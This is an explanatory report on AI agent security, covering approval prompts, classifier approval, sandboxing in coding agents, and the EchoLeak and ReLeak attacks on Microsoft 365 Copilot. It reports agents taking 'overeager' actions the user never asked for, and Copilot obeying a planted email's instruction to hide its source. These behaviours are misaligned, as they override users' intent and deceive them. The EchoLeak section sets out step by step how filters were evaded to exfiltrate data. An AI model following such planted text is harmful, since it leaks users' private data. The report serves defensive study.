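The 93% approval rate in Anthropic's logs had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. They evidently read plans before answering, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to security.

Experienced users let Claude act without approval about twice as often as new users did, and they also interrupted it more often. Interrupting is a reasonable way to catch an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it is much less useful against data theft, which can take a single command.

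Many users also configure their tools to skip approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node command, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found similar Python rules among a sizable minority of its staff. They argue that frequent prompts harm security by pushing frustrated users into Full Access mode, which has no sandbox.

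Developers describe their own habits more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, since people don't always notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports such unnoticed lapses in a study of 12 people.

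### Two controlled studies

Anthropic commissioned the larger study, in which 1,053 paid testers took part knowing only that it was a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

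The testers worked in a throwaway environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. The low overall rate may therefore exaggerate the problem. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. Even so, about a third of them let the assistant read private messages it didn't need to see.

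Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which probably helped. More than a third of the requests were also out of bounds, whereas a real user may see dozens of harmless requests before a bad one. The higher rate therefore probably overstates how well prompts perform at work.

Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who were asked to approve every action. Giving users control over the rules does little for safety if they put off the decision and then approve the action when asked.

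### Asking less often

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because the agent can act freely inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code, which then had to ask only when a command needed to reach a file or website outside the sandbox. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

Trębacz and colleagues give a similar account of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need approval to leave it. That is still too many requests for anyone to study closely, and they deserve more attention than the average action because each would allow an exception to the isolation. Three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they pay less attention when a sandbox surrounds the agent, which makes sense for actions inside the sandbox but not for requests to leave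 it.

### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it decides:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can check later.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking.
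3. If the first pass objects, the classifier reasons through the case at greater length, which clears most false alarms.
4. If it still objects, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not web pages, files or Claude's explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly. But a model misled by planted text still writes the action that the classifier reviews, as with the critic in Chrome.

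Among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier is weakest at judging what the user has agreed to, which is what an attentive user would judge best.

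These are the main results for both kinds of reviewer. Only the first two rows come from the same test:

| Test | Reviewer | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | Paid testers | 13.6% |
| The same commands | Claude Code's classifier | 89% |
| Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day | People outside the software industry | 59.6% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code's classifier | 83% |
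| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Claude Code's classifier | 94.3% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Codex's Auto-review | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | Codex's Auto-review | 99.3% |

In Anthropic's controlled study, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

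This is a strong argument for preferring the classifier to a distracted user, but both can make mistakes. With manual approval, a careful user can inspect every command and refuse a bad one. Auto mode removes that check, so protection is limited by the classifier's accuracy. An attacker can also test attacks on the classifier in advance, which is hard to do with a user they don't know. A network rule that blocks a destination doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, so a persuasive request can't get around it.

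Anthropic mostly agrees, calling auto mode one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But auto mode and the sandbox are separate settings, so a session can use auto mode without the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a closer connection in Codex, where the reviewer rules only on requests to leave the sandbox, and the limits on files and network stay in place. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead this reviewer too, and they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

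In the July 2026 evaluation, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The Codex result is more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped most of them but far from all. Anthropic paid for the evaluation, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

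Anthropic has nonetheless made classifier approval the default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions. Claude in Chrome made the same mechanism its default in August 2026, and users who prefer to approve actions themselves have to change a setting. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which makes the commercial appeal clear.

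### Where a prompt still helps

Confirmation prompts are easy to add to almost any tool. With a sandbox, someone has to decide in advance what the agent may access, and Anthropic acknowledges that each new capability requires more configuration. Some decisions also can't be made in advance. For example, a rule can let an agent use an airline's website, but it can't settle whether the traveler wants a lounge pass.

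Prompts therefore suit actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to describe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes sorting actions by risk, so that safe ones run without approval, risky ones need approval and some are always blocked. Blocking is a form of isolation if software outside the model enforces it.

Confirmation prompts fail when they come too often or show a command the user can't interpret. They can also fail when the details on the screen come from the attacker. If planted text has replaced Bob's email address with a plausible fake, the user sees a request to approve an email to Bob and has little reason to refuse.

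Anthropic's rule is to "match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight". It launched Claude Code with confirmation prompts because most developers can read shell commands. It gave Cowork a virtual machine because an office worker shouldn't have to work out that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes files.

The rule makes sense for office workers but relies too much on developers' attention, since a developer who can understand a command may not read the fiftieth one of the day carefully. It also can't be followed everywhere. Cowork's virtual machine doesn't cover the accounts a user connects, so the people Anthropic considers least able to judge an agent's actions still depend on approvals, their own or a classifier's, to protect their email.

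## How are shipped coding agents sandboxed and cut off from the network?

OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor sandbox their agents' shell commands by default. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but users have to turn it on. All three restrict where commands can write while letting them read almost anything on the computer. They differ most on network access. Codex turns it off, Claude Code opens it one site at a time, and Cursor opens it in advance to dozens of sites. Agents that run in a vendor's cloud work on a separate machine, away from the user's files.

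### What a package install can touch

When a developer asks a coding agent to add a charting library to a website, the agent might run `npm install`, which downloads the library and its dependencies from a public registry. Some packages run a setup script during installation. Without a sandbox, that script has all of the developer's permissions, so it can read the login keys in the home folder, change files that run whenever a terminal opens, and contact any server. If text planted by an attacker tricks the agent into running some other command, that command has the same access.

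A sandbox should let the install finish and block everything else. Its limits have to cover every process the install command starts, including the setup script.

On macOS, coding agents usually use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing tool. The agent's software starts a command with a profile of what the command may do, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the profile. For example, a profile can let npm save a library in the project folder but stop the library's install script from changing the terminal's startup files.

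On Linux, Bubblewrap gives the command a restricted view of the computer. According to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), Codex uses it to make the whole disk read-only except for chosen folders and to block network access. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, restricts which files a program may use without changing its view of the computer. In November 2025, Codex still used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp, a filter on programs' requests to the kernel, to block the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Codex now keeps Landlock only as a fallback, while Cursor uses Landlock first and falls back on Bubblewrap.

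Windows had nothing as convenient. Wiesen, the engineer who built Codex's Windows sandbox, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that in September 2025 Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. OpenAI considered and rejected three built-in options. AppContainer suits apps with few, predictable needs, but a coding agent may run any tool a developer has. Windows Sandbox opens a disposable desktop without the developer's own files and tools, and it isn't included in Windows Home. Integrity labels would have let other low-trust programs write to the project too.

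OpenAI used restricted tokens instead. Every Windows process carries a token that identifies the user it acts for. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and a second identity, which exists only for the sandbox, have permission to change the file. Codex gives the second identity write access to the project folder, so npm can install the library there but can't write to the rest of the user's files.

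Blocking network access was harder because Windows Firewall can't pick out a process by that second identity. The first prototype could only change network settings that some programs ignore. OpenAI therefore had Codex create two extra Windows accounts, one of which the firewall keeps offline, and run commands under them. InfoQ (2026) reported on this redesign in June. The new version needs an administrator's permission to set up, and Codex still offers the earlier one as a setting.

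A container gives the command its own set of files, so the setup script can't read the developer's keys unless someone has shared the folder that holds them. But a container uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could expose the host. gVisor reduces this risk by handling many of the container's requests in a separate program, and a virtual machine runs its own kernel. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than small virtual machines for this reason, but leaves open how Seatbelt compares with either.

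### Comparing the defaults

The defaults for the first four products below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox.

| Product | Sandbox | Where commands can write | What commands can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | On by default | Project and temporary folders | Almost the whole computer | None |
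| Cursor | On by default | Project and temporary folders | Almost the whole computer | Dozens of built-in sites |
| Claude Code | Opt-in | Project and a temporary folder | Almost the whole computer | Each new site needs approval |
| Codex cloud | Always enforced | OpenAI's container | OpenAI's container | None after setup |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Always enforced | GitHub's build environment | GitHub's build environment | Limited by a firewall |

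Under the network rules in the table, Codex CLI can't reach the registry to install the charting library until the developer approves it. Cursor installs the library without prompting the developer because the registry is already on its built-in allowlist.

Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program on the user's computer that checks each site against a list of allowed sites, which starts empty. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission the first time it tries to reach the registry, and approval lasts for the rest of the session. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default, Claude names the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews the command and the sites together. Approval lasts only for that command.

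Codex cloud first runs a setup phase with network access to install the packages the project needs. It then deletes any passwords and keys that the setup used, disconnects the container from the network and starts the agent. If someone tricks the agent, it has no secrets from setup to steal and, by default, no way to send anything out. The drawback is that the agent can't download another library if it finds it needs one halfway through. This arrangement also doesn't protect against a malicious package that the developer already uses, because the package's script would run during setup, when the secrets and the network are both available.

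GitHub's coding agent can push only to branches whose names start with "copilot/", where the project's usual reviews still apply. Google's Jules, the web version of Claude Code, and Cursor's cloud agents also run on their vendors' machines. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval.

Gemini CLI, Google's local coding agent, has a separate policy for each approval mode. Barbaste and colleagues found that these policies set which folders the agent can read and change, which sites it can reach, and which environment variables it removes. Developers often keep passwords in those variables. The code editor Zed blocks network access and writing outside the project by default, much as Codex does. Snowflake offers the same kind of sandbox in its own coding agent but calls it experimental in *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*.

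Codex has the strictest local default, but it is also the easiest to remove. When a user turns network access on, commands can reach any site unless the user also turns on a separate feature that restricts them to a list. Cursor's first sandbox gave commands no network access, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, but Cursor has since become more permissive.

By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. An attacker's page can still be in the index, so OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

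### Broad reading and granted exceptions

Development tools need little configuration when commands can read the whole disk, because compilers and libraries are scattered across it. On Windows, OpenAI had to add permissions so that its new sandbox accounts could read the developer's files. But the developer's passwords and keys are on the same disk, and if commands can read them, only the network rules stop a tricked agent from sending them out.

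Users can set tighter limits on what an agent can read. In October 2026, Cursor added a mode that asks before the agent reads anything outside the project. Claude Code can block such reads too, or hide particular secrets from commands. One option gives a command a placeholder instead of the real password, so a script that steals it gets nothing useful. The proxy substitutes the password only in requests to approved sites. But Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to protect, so developers have to name each one.

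All three local products also allow exceptions, because some tools don't work in a sandbox. Docker, for example, doesn't work in Claude Code's. If a command fails in that sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In Codex, the user decides whether to allow an exception, unless they have turned on Auto-review. In Cursor and in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides.

Letting a classifier lift a sandbox's limits weakens the case for calling the sandbox isolation. The operating system enforces those limits on commands inside the sandbox, whatever the agent does. But the defense against commands running outside it is a model, so an attack that fools both the agent and the classifier gets past the limits. Companies can restore the hard limit in Claude Code by banning retries outside the sandbox and locking the list of sites.

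Administrators and users may want to set Claude Code to quit when its sandbox can't start, because by default it runs commands without the sandbox. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux, so commands aren't sandboxed when a developer runs Claude Code directly on Windows.

### The agents without a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents in versions from July 2026. They found that three have operating-system sandboxes, namely Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, whose sandbox is opt-in. Building one takes thousands of lines of code. Hermes and OpenCode have none, though they are among the largest projects. This contradicts what the study suggested in April, that smaller projects lacked the resources to build sandboxes. It covered eight agents then, and only the two largest had sandboxes on several platforms.

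Hermes, from Nous Research, relies on the environment the user runs it in, such as a container, for isolation. Its own defenses mainly scan project files, saved memories and add-ons for planted instructions. When it runs directly on a computer, it also refuses to run a dozen kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing the disk, even if the user has turned off approvals.

OpenCode focuses on parsing commands, breaking each one into parts so that a user who always allows `git commit` doesn't also allow every other use of Git. But it allows almost everything inside the project by default. Mistral Vibe relies on permission rules and prompts.

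Pi is the only one of the eleven agents whose developers present the lack of a sandbox as a security decision. They argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's tools run with the user's full permissions, and users who want isolation can add it through an extension, with options including Anthropic's sandbox and a small virtual machine.

Pi's developers are right about the misunderstanding. A developer who turns on Claude Code's sandbox might reasonably expect it to cover all of Claude Code, but it covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and the list of sites approved for commands doesn't limit the fetching tool. Anthropic explains this in its documentation, but many users won't read it.

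However, the argument supports putting the whole agent in a container better than shipping no sandbox, because most people don't add isolation themselves. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 coding agent users, 38.2% said they currently used a sandbox and 51.5% said they had never used one. Most of those without one had never considered it. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the rate of sandbox use among ordinary developers may be lower. On the other hand, 26 of the 68 used Codex, which sandboxes commands automatically, so some of them may have been using a sandbox without realizing it.

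### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates code differently in each of its main products, depending on which files the agent needs and what its users can be expected to understand.

When Claude writes and runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for the session. The code can't access the user's computer, so Claude can't work on projects stored there, and the main danger is to Anthropic's own systems and other customers. Most of the security work before launch was therefore standard for a cloud service, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services to each other.

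Claude Code uses the local sandbox described earlier, which cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic published the sandbox's code so that outsiders can inspect it. A process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it.

Claude Cowork also works on the user's files, but its Linux virtual machine can access only a folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Access to the selected folder can be read-only, or can allow changes but not deletions. The user's passwords stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms and enforces two of them from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so those two would hold even if the agent gained complete control of the virtual machine.

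While the agent loop also ran inside the machine, no outside process could exempt a command. This was the strictest of the three designs, but Anthropic abandoned it because of the startup failures mentioned earlier. With the loop outside, Claude can still respond when the machine fails and help find the fault.

Anthropic moved local tool servers, small programs that connect Claude to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), out of the virtual machine for different reasons. They were hard to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some could not work there at all because they had to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

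Anthropic says that moving the loop barely affected security, because the machine still controls which files and network any code Claude runs can access. That seems fair, but moving the tool servers weakened security more. An attacker who plants an instruction that gets Claude to use one of these servers can now do whatever that server can do on the real computer.

Isolation caused another problem that Anthropic hadn't foreseen. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect anything inside it. Security teams asked why, and the reason was that the barrier around Claude also blocks their monitoring. Administrators can now export logs, but only afterward, so they still can't monitor activity live. A company that must monitor all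 its computers might reject Cowork for this reason, even though the isolation makes the product safer.

### Approved addresses

The Cowork leak described earlier, which an outside party reported to Anthropic, went through the approved domain for Anthropic's own API. The software enforcing the list of approved domains checked only where a request was going, so approving that domain allowed every API function, including file uploads to any customer's account.

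The proxy that Anthropic added in response accepts only the virtual machine's own token and blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other material. It has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer.

Anthropic also concludes from the leak that companies should be wary of security software they write themselves, because the virtual machine and gVisor had worked while Anthropic's own list checker failed. This is good advice about components, but the policy was mostly at fault, since a well-tested proxy with the same rule would also have let the files out.

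The same problem affects Cursor's built-in list, which includes github.com, gitlab.com and all of Google's API addresses. Developers need these sites for downloads, but all of them also accept data. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic could fix Cowork's leak neatly because it runs the API and knows which token belongs to which machine. Cursor doesn't run GitHub, so it would find it harder to tell a developer's legitimate upload from a theft.

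A shorter list of allowed domains helps. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* gives an example that allows only the npm registry, the main Python registry and the domain where GitHub hosts files. Few developers are likely to write such a list for every project, but a company can set one for all its staff.

### What remains exposed

A sandbox doesn't protect the project, because the agent has to change it. For instance, Docker's sandboxes for coding agents block outside connections by default but give the agent the developer's actual project folder. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that the agent can delete any file there and that changes take effect on the developer's disk immediately. The developer can restore files already committed to version control. For folders without version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode.

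The developer will probably run the agent's code outside the sandbox, in an ordinary terminal, and later deploy it to customers. If planted text has made the agent write harmful code, the sandbox only delays the harm, and someone has to notice the code in review to prevent it.

Some project files also control the agent. NVIDIA's AI red team considers it mandatory to block changes to configuration files, writes outside the project, and connections to arbitrary sites. Codex makes its own settings folder read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox protects its settings and its skills, which are saved instructions for particular tasks. Cursor protects its settings but lets sandboxed commands change its rules and skills. A malicious instruction planted in a rule or skill could affect the agent in later sessions, even after the page or file it came from is gone.

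The network isolation failures that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 concerned test environments, not these products' sandboxes.

Connected accounts are the largest gap in this isolation. Codex asks for approval before connector actions that have side effects, but it relies on the connector to declare them. A user can inspect a local connector and keep the same version, but a remote one can change after the user has approved it, as Anthropic points out.

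A developer can run all of Claude Code, including its tool servers, in a container or virtual machine. This closes most of the gaps on the developer's computer, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do through a connector to GitHub or Slack.

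## What did EchoLeak show about Microsoft 365 Copilot's defenses?

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, works mainly with the kind of connected accounts that a coding agent's sandbox doesn't protect. In 2025 the EchoLeak attack showed that a stranger could make Copilot leak private data by sending the user one email, despite several defenses from Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and nobody is known to have exploited it. But researchers found similar leaks in 2026, and by default Copilot still reads outside email alongside private files.

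### From discovery to disclosure

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. It found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Doyle (2025), in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability “EchoLeak” Found in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, dates the final fix to May. Microsoft applied this fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

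The flaw became public on June 11, about five months after Aim found it. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss thought that was a very long time for a fix. He attributed this partly to the problem being new, since many teams at Microsoft had to learn about it first.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both classify it as an attack that needs no special access and no action by the victim.

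Neither Microsoft nor Aim knew of any customer who had lost data. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited. Microsoft was probably in a good position to check, because in the most dangerous version of the attack the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services.

### What "zero-click" means here

The victim only had to use Copilot as usual after the email arrived. They didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything.

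When a manager asks Copilot how parental leave works at the company, Copilot searches the manager's mailbox, files, chats and internal sites, then puts the most relevant passages into the model's context along with the question. If the search picks up the attacker's email, the instructions planted in it enter the context alongside the company's documents.

The attacker can't know what the manager will ask, so Aim wrote an email that would match many common office questions (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

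The planted instructions were to provide the most sensitive information in Copilot's context, which could include the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had fetched for it. The manager has access to more than this, but Copilot fetches documents because they are relevant to someone's work, so they may well be confidential.

### The defenses Aim got past

Copilot's first defense was a prompt-injection classifier, which should have kept the email from reaching the model. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the email's recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia notes that developers need good examples of real injections to train such classifiers, and that these examples are scarce.

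The second defense removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown. This gave Aim a working attack, although the user still had to click the link.

Aim then replaced the link with an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the data could leave as soon as the answer appeared. Copilot's filter should have removed external images too, but it had the same gap.

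The last defense was the browser, which would load images on Copilot's page only from a list of addresses Microsoft had set. An attacker's server wouldn't be on the list, but Microsoft's own SharePoint and Teams were, and both had functions that would contact an outside address on the browser's behalf. The SharePoint route worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams route needed no such step, so the data could leave that way even though the browser applied the list correctly.

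Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the user to the strange email. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

### Why the layers failed together

Aim studied the filters one at a time until it had a way past each, and then combined the methods. If three filters each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. That estimate doesn't apply to an attack designed to get past every filter.

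The defenses also backed each other up less than they seemed to. The same gap let through both links and images. The browser's list of allowed domains didn't apply to links, so an attack that relied on the user clicking a link had one fewer defense to get past.

Of the three defenses, only the classifier was a model. The link filter and the browser's list were ordinary software with fixed rules. The list, a form of egress control, failed for the same reason that Claude Cowork's list of approved domains later did.

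These filters mattered so much because Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private documents, a stranger's email in the same context, and answers that could trigger an external request. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated on a dozen products. Gruss likewise said the basic flaw in agents is that they use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

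Ravia calls this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data elsewhere in its context without the user's consent. He hopes a precise name will lead to precise defenses, as it did for one common kind of memory bug. The name describes the problem well, but a violation may be hard to recognize, because a supplier who writes "please send me the figures from your last report" is also asking for private data. Aim sells a guardrail against scope violations, and if it works by judging the text of emails, it will have trouble with requests like this.

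*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, recommends isolating the scope of prompts and sandboxing the model's output, as well as better filters. One output rule could stop the model from writing web addresses at all, which wouldn't require judging whether an email is malicious. Copilot's software could add links to the documents it had retrieved, leaving the model no address in which to hide stolen data. This would probably make Copilot only slightly less useful, since an office assistant mostly needs to link to documents it has just read. Chrome has a milder version of this rule, which restricts the URLs that Gemini writes.

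### Microsoft's layered defense

On July 29, 2025, seven weeks after the disclosure, Microsoft published a general account of its approach. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The account doesn't mention EchoLeak, but it covers the same kinds of defense:

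| Measure | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Probabilistic | The model may not follow them |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | Probabilistic | The model may still follow the marked text |
| Prompt Shields, a classifier | Probabilistic | It can miss new or well-disguised attacks |
| Permissions and data governance | Deterministic | Copilot can still use whatever the rules allow |
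| Blocking known leak paths | Deterministic | Other paths stay open |
| User consent | A fixed pause, but a human judgment | The user may approve a harmful action |

Spotlighting can mark untrusted text by putting delimiters around it, inserting a special character between all its words, or encoding the whole text so that it looks nothing like the user's request. In each case, the system prompt tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text.

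Microsoft trains Prompt Shields on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. To help with the shortage of examples, Microsoft has released more than 370,000 prompts from a public contest in which over 800 people attacked an email assistant's defenses.

Data governance covers permissions, sensitivity labels and loss-prevention rules, which can keep some files away from Copilot. In Microsoft's example of consent, Copilot drafts an email in Outlook and the user has to approve and send it. That protects against an unwanted email but wouldn't have helped against EchoLeak, because browsers load images without the user's approval.

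Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every one. This is the right aim, but its deterministic blocks don't fully achieve it. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that method, and it took similar steps against certain untrusted links. It also says it looks for variants of every reported flaw. But these blocks close only the paths they cover, and they can miss others, such as EchoLeak's unusual link format and its detour through Teams.

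### Leaks after EchoLeak

In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, which also scored 9.3 and required no action by the user, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). The public description mentions only "command injection", so it is unclear whether planted text was the cause.

Other attacks needed a click. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one called Reprompt, in which a single click let an attacker keep sending Copilot new commands from a server. Because those commands arrived later, nobody could tell from the first prompt what the attacker would take.

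In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's Enterprise Search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the attack used a malicious link with a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to catch it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw as critical but scores it only 6.5. In August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with text planted in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

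Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer office tasks, had a related problem. A malicious add-on could steal mail and files despite the sandbox, according to PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*.

The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same research team, now part of Cato Networks. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. As with EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email, which could sit unread until the user asked Copilot for something.

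AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and that a documented sandbox block on outgoing traffic failed, presumably on the code route. An assistant that can create files and run code has more ways to send data out than one that only writes answers, so each new feature gives Microsoft more routes to block.

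The image route went through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The list of approved image addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing, Teams and SharePoint. Microsoft may have changed the list since then, but the two attacks support Anthropic's warning about approving whole domains.

Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, 2026, and Cato knows of no customers affected. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits from that conclusion, but ReLeak supports it because a stranger's email could still enter the same context as private data, and an image could still carry the data out.

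Microsoft can protect every customer at once by fixing a flaw on its servers, and no one is known to have stolen data using EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak. That record depends on researchers finding each flaw before criminals do.

### Can Copilot keep outside email away from private data?

Administrators can stop Copilot from using email from outside the organization by turning on a new setting, which Microsoft describes in *MC1301714* (2026), a notice to administrators. Microsoft released the setting as a preview in June 2026 and left it off by default. In November it postponed the general release from early 2027 to June 2027, two years after EchoLeak became public.

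The rule compares the sender's domain with the organization's own. In a test described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), Copilot could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule also covers mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so Copilot may answer the same question differently afterward.

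This rule counts as isolation, and it would have stopped EchoLeak at the first step. But it is much more restrictive than a quarantined model, which could have summarized the email. With the rule on, Copilot can't tell a sales manager what a customer wrote last week.

Office 365 for IT Pros expects some organizations to object for this reason and suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives. The rule also treats mail between a company's own linked Microsoft 365 environments as external.

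Even with the rule on, Copilot still trusts SharePoint and OneDrive, where files can also come from outsiders. An outside email that a colleague pastes into an internal message would presumably get past the rule too.

The protection Microsoft has turned on by default is another detector. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), Defender for Office 365 began looking for prompt injections in incoming email in July 2026. It treats any it finds as phishing and holds them back before they reach the mailbox, where Copilot could read them. The feature comes only with the more expensive plans, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) says shared mailboxes probably need a license as well. It should stop many crude attacks, but EchoLeak's email got past a classifier because it looked like ordinary instructions to an employee.

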